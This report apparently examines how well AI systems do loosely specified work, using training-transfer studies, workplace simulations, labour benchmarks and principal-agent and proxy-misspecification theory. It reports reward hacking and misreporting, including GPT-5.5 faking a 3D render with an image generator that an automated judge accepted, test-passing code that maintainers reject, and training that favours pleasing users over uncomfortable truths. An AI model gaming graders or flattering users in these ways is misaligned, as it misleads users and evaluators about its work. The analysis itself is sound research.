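| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths column gives the percentage of correct answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation, and their scores show how often a judge model picks the trained model's answer over another model's.

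Training on maths problems whose answers can be checked exactly also improved conversation, producing 45% of the gain that chat training achieved on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the same benchmarks. By contrast, chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did, even though its reward model was never given a correct answer.

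Some of the difference between the chat scores may reflect preferences that the reward model and the judge share. Chat training made answers longer, but the chat-trained model still led 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. It used 16 tests to compare 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% in the subjects the models had trained on but fell by 3.19% in other subjects. A few large falls may account for much of the average fall, as one programming model lost 23%. In a controlled experiment, training on maths helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with questions about law, finance and medicine.

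The models' different starting points may help explain these results. Yin, Fu and colleagues began with a model that had only learned to predict text, so almost any practice might have taught it to give more useful answers. Hu and colleagues used models that could already follow instructions. Their legal and financial questions also had answer keys, so the experiment tested transfer to less structured reasoning, not to looser goals.

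Both studies found that training on less structured material helped with maths and programming more than training on maths and programming helped with less structured tasks. Exact checks alone are therefore unlikely to be enough for loosely specified work. Combining them with rubrics may work better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others outperformed using either reward alone.

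### A model of automation driven by data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, provide an economic model of which tasks AI might take over first. The productivity of AI at a task depends on how much useful data exists for it:

productivity = f × (data)^η

The number f differs between tasks and measures how well data turns into productivity. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. Suppose that η is 0.5, and that f is 1 for checking invoices and 0.25 for planning a marketing campaign. AI would need 100 units of data to reach a productivity of 10 at checking invoices. To reach the same productivity at planning campaigns, where f is a quarter as large, it would need 1,600 units, or 16 times as much data.

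In this model, firms accumulate data as a by-product of work, so the more they produce of something, the more data they have about it. That data improves AI at the task and can make AI cheaper than labour. It can also help with related tasks, much as maths training improved conversation. Even without this help, AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks if they are hard enough to substitute for one another, but the last ones take a very long time.

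Farboodi and colleagues suggest that f could reflect how quickly a task generates useful data. Tasks that people can easily verify would then have a high f, while long tasks with few reward signals would have a low one. This would explain why AI improved at programming before marketing strategy. But they offer this as an interpretation, and neither derive it from their model nor measure f for real tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who built the RL Feasibility Index, overstate this when they say the paper argues that verifiability and dense rewards are the main factors.

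The model also leaves out part of the problem with loosely specified work. It gives every task an f above zero, so more data always helps, but a law firm with 10,000 old memos may have no record of which ones served their clients well. Farboodi and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula makes a substantial assumption by tying productivity closely to a statistical measure of error. Developers measure error against a chosen answer or score, so an AI system could improve on that measure without giving better advice.

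### Simulated workplaces

Farboodi and colleagues expect ordinary work to supply the training data once AI can do a task at all. Before then, developers have to pay people to produce it. Some buy simulated workplaces, in which an agent practises on copies of office software without touching real customers or money. A developer specifies what the agent can see and do, then adds tasks, each with an instruction and a grader. For example, an agent might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare the table with a reference solution.

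Barber and Denain report that a training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Copying a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. They also cite an estimate that developers may spend another $2,400 on computing for each task during training. These costs make it more worthwhile to simulate work that many firms do in much the same way, because one simulation can then prepare an agent for all of them.

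Companies are investing heavily in these simulations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato raised the money in October 2026 and pays professionals to rebuild their jobs in areas such as accounting, customer support and human resources. Its graders check whether the agent followed the rules as well as whether it got the right result. Stanciuc also reports that micro1, another training company, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar purposes. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for training environments in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

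The growth of this market is weak evidence that AI automation is moving into tasks with loosely specified goals. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office procedures fit this perfectly. Filing an expense report, for example, has a clear right result. Barber and Denain also list making slides from a short brief, where the right result is less clear and a simulation cannot easily reproduce how an audience would react.

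Simulations can give agents vague instructions while keeping the grader exact. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated calendar system succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar and about 40% when it only described the calendar in ordinary language. In the second case, the agent had to work out which calendar the person meant, but the grader already had the answer. Such practice can teach agents to interpret incomplete instructions, as long as someone knows the right interpretation.

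### A loose goal for the user, a definite score in training

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explicitly replaces the goal as part of its method. It expands a user's short request into a longer task description and attaches a rubric that draws on human expertise. Many different answers can still earn a high score, but the criteria for success are now definite enough for a computer to calculate a reward, even though the original request was not.

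People can compare two letters without defining what makes a letter good, and a reward model trained on their choices can then give any new letter an exact score. A judge model also turns a loose goal into a number when it marks a letter out of 10. Developers still need a measure of success, but for many tasks that have no exact test, they can build one from opinions and partial lists of criteria.

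A proxy built this way reflects the views of whoever supplied the ratings or criteria. The bakery owner probably had no part in that, and she doesn't see the rubric when she asks about her lease. She can add her own instructions, such as a request for a short memo or for alternatives to legal action. For anything she doesn't specify, the system relies on what earned high scores in training, so how good its choices are depends on how well those scores match what she would have wanted.

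## How well AI does loosely specified work

Professionals would now accept much of the loosely specified work that AI produces, at least when the request contains everything the AI needs to know. It is less clear how much leaving part of the goal unstated lowers quality, because most tests also vary the skill a task demands and the time it would take a person. A task can be very difficult without being loosely specified. Research mathematics, for example, has an exact goal.

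AI's results on exact and open-ended work look enormously different if we ignore how the tests are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with exact answers. The same model scored only 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, though this was still the best result in a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026). But an answer on GDP.pdf counts only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for it, and there are about 13 criteria per document (1,275 for 100 documents). A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would meet them all only about a third of the time, if its mistakes were unrelated. A model can therefore score low even when it does most of the work well.

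### Workers' ratings of AI answers

The broadest test of whether people would accept AI's work comes from MIT. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected about 60,000 ratings from experienced workers:

1. GPT-4 picked out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time.
2. GPT-5 wrote short scenarios based on these tasks, and workers rejected any that were unrealistic.
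3. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in up to 700 words.
4. Somebody with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

A rating of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. Across 6,648 tasks, 60% of answers were rated at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% were rated 9.

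Mertens and colleagues found that AI improves in a "rising tide", getting better at most tasks at once, rather than in "crashing waves", where it goes from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on much shorter and much longer tasks rose at a similar pace, by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the gains were similar across most occupational groups.

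Task length had little effect on AI's success rate. The results imply that an AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On an earlier set of software and research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the same increase in length would reduce success from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may explain the difference, since METR's tasks were more deterministic. For example, a single bug can make a program fail its tests, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Long tasks may therefore be easier for AI when their goals allow many acceptable answers.

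Success rates by occupation do not suggest that loose goals are a major obstacle. Management tasks had a success rate of 56.0%, almost the same as computer and mathematical tasks (55.6%). Office and administrative tasks had a higher rate, 63.9%, but they were also shorter, taking a person 3.2 hours on average compared with 16.8 hours for management. Longer tasks succeeded less often overall, and this would account for nearly five points of the eight-point gap between the two groups. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%.

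However, the researchers removed one important kind of looseness by requiring every scenario to contain all the information needed to complete the task. The models could not open files or consult anyone. Raters also judged only the answer itself, and a marketing manager can tell from a campaign plan whether it looks usable, but not whether it would bring in customers.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will meet the minimum standard on 88 to 97% of such tasks. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes progress will continue at the same pace. The newest models they tested are more than a year old, so current models probably do better than the 2025 figures.

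### Success in real conversations

People who use AI at work can add information as they go, which may explain why real conversations often succeed even on long tasks. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations from November 2025 had succeeded and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The success rate was 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours in API traffic and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. METR's benchmark had put the 50% point at two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the conversations.

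Users of Claude.ai can split a task into steps and correct each one. Someone who asks for a product launch plan, for example, can mention the budget after seeing a draft that would cost too much. Users also tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to succeed at, so the success rate in the report is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of their work.

More complex tasks had only slightly lower success rates. Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree and 70% of those that required less than a high school education. Anthropic based these categories on the schooling needed to understand the user's prompt, which reflects a task's difficulty more than how loosely it is specified. A tax question with one right answer may require a degree to understand, while almost anyone can understand a loosely specified request for a wedding speech.

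### Comparing AI's work with professionals'

Two well-known benchmarks use complete pieces of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Epoch AI explains that an expert sees the request and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a professional, and ranks them. When OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, with a score of 47.6%. (TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* calls this a win rate, but it includes ties.) By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of comparisons and tying another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

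The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and web apps. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Early coverage, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 of its 240 projects that people had judged by then.

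Some of this improvement came from giving the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until they fixed it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models, because it costs more to run.

The table shows how much these tests differ. It also includes APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files.

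| Test | What the AI receives | Who judges | Average human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A short, complete scenario | A worker in the occupation | 11 hours | 60% (all 41 models) |
| GDPval | A complete brief and any files needed | Experts, blind | 7 hours | 74%, including ties (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | A clear request and cluttered files | A model with a rubric | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
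| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | People, against a professional's work | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The most likely reason for the gap is the type of output. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, whereas the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require agents to work with images, sound and complicated design software. Human judgement and missing information cannot explain the gap, because people judge the results on both benchmarks and both supply everything the task requires. Length does not seem to explain it either, since models do no worse on the longer projects within the Remote Labor Index.

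The Remote Labor Index also suggests that AI judges can overstate success rates. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched people's verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model but faked it with an image generator, which only someone who opened the model would notice. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Claude may similarly overstate success when it judges its own conversations, although most of them produced text, which is easier to inspect.

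### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Researchers can test whether performance drops when people judge success by applying an exact test and a human judgement to the same work, which keeps difficulty and length constant. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this for software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. METR took fixes that five AI models wrote for 95 of these problems and showed those that passed the tests to four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

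METR also gave the maintainers 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, a good indication of how loosely the standard is defined. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

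Loose standards explain only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which are partly matters of judgement. They rejected others for failing to solve the problem or for breaking something else. The tests missed these errors, but better tests could catch them.

The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

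A more recent benchmark, FrontierCode, builds maintainers' standards into the scoring. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task turning their judgement into written criteria. Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest group of tasks in June 2026, at 13.4%. This does not mean that the gap METR found has widened, because these tasks were chosen to be hard and there is no matching score from ordinary tests.

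### Requests with missing information

To test the effect of an incomplete request, researchers need instead to keep the judge the same and vary how much information the request contains. In Agentic AI Foundation's simulated calendar system, for example, the agents' success rate fell from about 90% to about 40% when requests described the calendar instead of naming it. If the agents did the rest of the task equally well in both cases, they identified the right calendar about 44% of the time (0.40 ÷ 0.90).

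Software benchmarks sometimes test loosely specified work by accident. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that programmers wrote the original problem descriptions for colleagues, who could discuss them at length before settling on a fix. The tests often check for that particular fix, so an agent may solve the problem as described and still fail because the tests require something the description doesn't mention. OpenAI reports similar cases in SWE-bench Verified, even though people had screened its tests for fairness. When METR had maintainers review failed fixes for 27 of the benchmark's problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but this sample is too small to show that such cases are rare.

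A success rate alone doesn't show how an agent dealt with the missing information. An agent that failed may have noticed the gap and stopped, made a sensible guess that happened to be wrong, or not noticed that anything was missing. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent a single request and grade whatever it produces, without the back-and-forth that people use to work out what is wanted. An agent that replied with a good question would therefore fail, even though a good colleague would often ask one.

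Asking clarifying questions can help an agent a lot. In the calendar example, asking which calendar the person meant might raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 90% while interrupting the person only once. If the request already named the calendar, the same question would only waste the person's time. A fair test would therefore give agents complete and incomplete versions of the same request, allow them to ask questions, and count both unnecessary questions and wrong guesses.

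The calendar test is also easier than many loosely specified tasks because the missing detail is a fact the person already knows and could state straight away. A chief executive who asks for a letter to shareholders may not know what tone she wants until she reads a draft, so asking her might not help. Showing her two short openings in different styles would probably work better.

METR changed only how the work was judged, while the calendar test changed only the request. The two effects can't simply be added, because a person may accept a reasonable guess that an exact test would mark wrong.

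### A "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One good reason to expect such a gap is that exact checks give developers a cheaper and more reliable training reward than rubrics do. METR's results are also solid evidence of a gap in software.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. METR found that models' scores with maintainers rose more slowly than their scores on automated tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this estimate was very uncertain. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. Meanwhile, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

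The gap between AI's scores on exact tests and on open-ended work can also shrink because the exact tests have a maximum score. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems can gain only two more points, so almost any further progress on open-ended work will narrow the gap, even if AI is improving faster at mathematics on problems too hard for the benchmark to include.

Research is a useful test of the argument because it combines precisely and loosely specified work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The tested model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. The score is based on how much computing the model needs to reach a certain result, compared with an expert. If the expert needs 23 hours of computing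 and the model needs 10, the model is 2.3 times as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved that figure compared with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, although the plausible range is wide (1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach results that experts can reach, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has not sped up in the same way, and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

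This is strong evidence that AI can handle a lot of latitude, since nobody tells the model which experiments to run. It is weaker evidence about loose goals, because each problem comes with a score that defines what counts as better. Sherburn also set the problems in advance, so the results don't show whether AI can decide what is worth studying.

Anthropic tested something closer to that decision with TASTE, a benchmark of experienced AI safety researchers' preferences about research proposals. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% for agreement with the researchers' judgements, while human researchers scored 77%. Fable 5 is an older model than Opus 5.5, so the choice of model may explain part of the contrast with TasteVal. Anthropic also looked for proposals on which researchers agreed, because it needed a standard for marking the answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well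 AI judges proposals that divide experts, where the goal is loosest.

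## Why an incomplete measure of success misdirects effort

Employers had trouble with incomplete measures of success long before anyone trained an AI system on a rubric. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that reward behaviour other than what they want from people. For example, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for research. A professor who neglects teaching may still understand that the university wants good teaching.

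Rewarding only part of what you want isn't always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and can have good reasons to reward only one. A university might reward research and rely on professors' pride in their work to maintain the quality of teaching. That can work only if people have motives other than the reward, and it is much less obvious that an AI system does.

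### Strong incentives and unmeasured duties

Economists have a standard model of this problem, from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer hires a worker who has two duties. The employer can measure the results of one duty, perhaps with some error, but not the other, and pays according to a simple rule:

pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

Their clearest result depends on three assumptions:

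- Effort is interchangeable. The worker has one supply of attention, and only the total is tiring.
- The worker will do a moderate amount of work without a bonus, and is happy to divide it however the employer asks.
- The unmeasured duty is essential, so the work is worth nothing to the employer if the worker neglects it completely.

Any positive bonus then leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured duty, because only that duty raises their pay, and the work becomes worthless. With no bonus, the worker does less in total but divides their effort sensibly, so the employer does best by paying a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income. Economists had usually treated workers' dislike of uncertain income as the reason for keeping bonuses small.

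They used the result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the completion date is easy to check. Homeowners also want courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, none of which they can measure. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

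A score can misdirect effort even if it includes both duties. Suppose a worker divides ten units of effort between speed and care. The true value of the work is speed multiplied by care, but the score is speed plus half of care.

| Speed | Care | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Every unit of effort that the worker moves from care to speed raises the score. The first unit lowers the true value only from 25 to 24, so an employer who saw only small changes might think the score was working well. Giving care the same weight as speed would not help, because every split would then score 10 and the worker would have no reason to prefer the best one. A more productive worker would not help either. With 20 units of effort, an even split would be worth 100, but maximising the original score would still produce work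 worth nothing.

Most duties do not compete this strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills, while nobody can measure how well they learn to think creatively. If the tests are perfectly accurate and the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate is:

bonus rate = value of one more unit of measured effort − (value of one more unit of unmeasured effort × units of unmeasured effort lost)

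Suppose that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes 0.6 units away from creative thinking, the best bonus rate is 0.4. If it instead adds 0.5 units to creative thinking, the best rate is 1.5. Whether an incomplete measure does harm therefore depends on whether effort on the things it includes reduces effort on the things it leaves out. A reward for accurate legal citations could improve the advice in a memo if both depend on reading the lease carefully.

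Employers can also divide the job. In the model, they do best by giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. By the same logic, a company might give an AI agent the measurable parts of a job and leave the others to salaried employees.

### Contracts, rewards and implied terms

The fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning. A salaried employee keeps working and following instructions, but an AI system that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from its attempts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests a weaker version of the idea, in which developers give a smaller reward for a measurable result, or none at all, if a large one would crowd out something important. For example, developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for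 accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows well. A large reward for speed could make the car worse at accommodating them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward that developers give an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave contracts incomplete because they cannot think of everything, writing it all down would cost too much, and no court could verify some conditions. Sometimes they also plan to settle the details later. Developers leave things out of rewards for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

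Incomplete contracts between people still work fairly well because they come with implied terms. A worker who is paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. If they broke it, they could lose money, their job or their reputation, and they would probably feel bad. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

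A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case the vase hardly matters, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that, to fill such gaps as people do, an AI system would have to predict what a community would consider wrong in the circumstances and give that prediction some weight when deciding what to do. A system that did only the first could predict that people would object to breaking the vase and still break it.

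### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when an incomplete proxy does harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of these features, and the system keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

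One of their examples is a program that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot total more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The figures below are invented, but they follow these rules and assume that none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

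| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low and the designers have enough diversity and well-being to give some up. After the midway point, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, ending lower than it started.

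The general result is more drastic. The true value eventually falls below any level that anyone cares to name, whichever features the proxy includes, under these conditions:

- The system pursues the same proxy indefinitely and gets as close to its maximum as possible.
- Giving up some of one feature always frees resources for another, and a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
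- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The third condition fails in the table because nothing there can fall below zero, so the loss stops growing at 14.1. Much loosely specified work probably has a floor too. A dull letter to shareholders, for example, can do only limited damage, but an agent that controls a company's customer accounts could do far more.

Real developers also stop training and revise their scores, so the first condition describes an extreme case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy can solve the problem in theory. In the table, revenue and engagement were the right features to include at the start, when they were scarce. The designers' mistake was to keep the same proxy after all four features had reached 5. Regular updates guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted features and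 doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Another solution is for the system to leave every omitted feature unchanged, but this is hard for features that nobody has listed.

People can update the proxy only if they notice what is getting worse. By the time a marketing strategy shows results, it may have driven away customers whom the company cannot win back. Updating the proxy therefore helps least with tasks whose outcomes are hardest to check.

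Later work disagrees somewhat about how worrying small errors in a proxy are. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can go badly wrong if it gives even a small reward to a step towards the goal. Suppose a sales agent gets 100 points for a sale, which takes 50 days of work, and 5 points for each day it spends in meetings with customers. The sale is worth only 2 points a day, so the agent scores more by holding meetings forever. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist at any level of error, however small. But the proxy constructed in the proof is not very natural, and the paper predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if they have to meet strict enough conditions. The proof therefore gives little indication of how likely disaster is with an ordinary rubric.

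### Goals beyond the score

An AI system that cared only about its score would ignore everything the score left out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a system that has also absorbed some of what its developers really want. They describe its behaviour with a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how far the score drives it:

weight on a scored quality = λ × its weight in the score + (1 − λ) × its true importance

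weight on an unscored quality = (1 − λ) × its true importance

To see how λ affects the split of effort, suppose two qualities are equally important but only one counts towards the score, with a weight equal to its importance. The system has 10 units of effort, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5 units on each. If λ is 0.9, the system spends 9.9 units on the scored quality and 0.1 on the other. If λ is 0.5, the split is 8 and 2, and if λ is 0.1, it is 5.5 and 4.5.

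Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality gets less effort than it should whenever λ is above zero, effort is limited and more effort on a quality brings diminishing returns. They say this shows that reward hacking is unavoidable. But the split of 5.5 and 4.5 also satisfies the theorem, and few people would notice the difference. How serious the problem is depends on λ, which they suggest estimating by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They do not measure it for any real system. They acknowledge that the distortion shrinks if effort on a scored quality also improves the unscored ones.

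They argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and 20 tools in 190, so the number of things that can go wrong may grow much faster than the number of checks. They add that a single overall score would not help because it compresses every quality into one number. This is not a good argument. In the speed-and-care example, the true value is also a single number, and a worker who maximised it would choose the best split. A single score misdirects effort if it leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight, and an expert's overall judgement of a letter may do this less than a long checklist. (Their further suggestion that very capable agents would start to undermine the evaluation itself is a conjecture, as they say.)

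### Whether a loose request is a misspecified objective

All these results are about objectives that a system maximises or that shape its behaviour through rewards. For a language model, that means the *training objective*, the score developers used to adjust the model before anyone used it. The *user's instruction* doesn't adjust the model in this way. When a chief executive types "write something for the shareholders", her satisfaction with the result doesn't change the model's weights unless developers later use her reaction for training.

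Her instruction is loosely specified because it leaves the tone open, but it doesn't ask for the wrong tone. The target of 20% more sign-ups by June is precise, but it is misspecified if the firm wants customers who stay. Making a request more precise can therefore make it worse. A capable model that works out what the user wants may do better with an open request than with a rigid target. This is a strong objection to the idea that automating loosely specified work necessarily gives machines the wrong goals.

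Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts and hid a term the parties had agreed to. They then described a dispute the term would settle and asked people and AI models to pick the right outcome from four options. In one case, a show was cancelled after a performer was injured, and the question was whether the booking agency should still get its commission. It should, because the hidden term protected the commission unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

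Across three such disputes, members of the public were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the models 88%. The models were right 87% of the time on a more varied set of 119 recent contracts. They had to work out a term that was missing from the text, which is close to the ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need. But they chose from four options, which is easier than writing the term. When Arbel and Hoffman asked models to reconstruct hidden terms in a separate set of 145 contracts, another model graded 61% of the answers as correct.

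Models also interpret simpler instructions well. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building tasks in which the speaker left out details but expected the listener to fill them in sensibly. The models did so in 89 to 98% of cases.

### When the inference is wrong

In the contract study, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that practice. (Another model decided which terms were usual, so these figures are approximate.) All six models got the same five contracts wrong, including a licence that unusually let its holder pass on the rights to anyone without asking. Similarly, the models in the building tasks still tended to choose the most plausible reading when the speaker meant everything literally. Inferring intent therefore works best for people who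 want what most people want, and is less reliable for someone like a chief executive who wants an unusually frank letter but doesn't say so.

Asking several models, or asking one model several times, may not reveal the problem. In the contract study, all six models chose the same wrong answer for two of the five contracts they all missed. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each programming task with missing details. For 50 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs did the same thing. Some of these shared readings were probably right, but the models often missed the intended one, and their agreement gave no sign that the request was ambiguous.

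Models also miss requirements that they could find. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) studied tasks with a lot of background material. Only 23.3% of the requirements could be inferred from the request alone, but nearly all the requirements could be traced to the background. When researchers told a model to extract the requirements, it recovered 94.4% of those they had held back for testing. It did not do this reliably when asked only to complete the task. A user with a loosely specified task may therefore get a better result by first asking the model to list what a good answer would need.

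*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on requests with unstated requirements, in simulations based on the actions available on an iPhone. For instance, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, though newer models have since replaced it. This figure probably understates how well agents handle ordinary requests, because the researchers, who work for a data company, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

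### The training objective behind the inference

Training shapes how a model responds even when it interprets a request correctly. If its raters preferred long, reassuring memos, the bakery owner may get one, even though the model could have inferred that she needed a short warning. Wang and Huang give a similar example, in which raters cannot easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, so training puts too much weight on pleasing the user. In both cases, the training objective is at fault, and the user's instruction may be perfectly reasonable.

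The two problems need different remedies. If the model has misunderstood the request, the user can add information or the model can ask for it. If training has given the model a bias, a clearer instruction helps only with the qualities the user thinks to mention. The bakery owner is unlikely to ask the model not to reassure her if she doesn't know it tends to do so.

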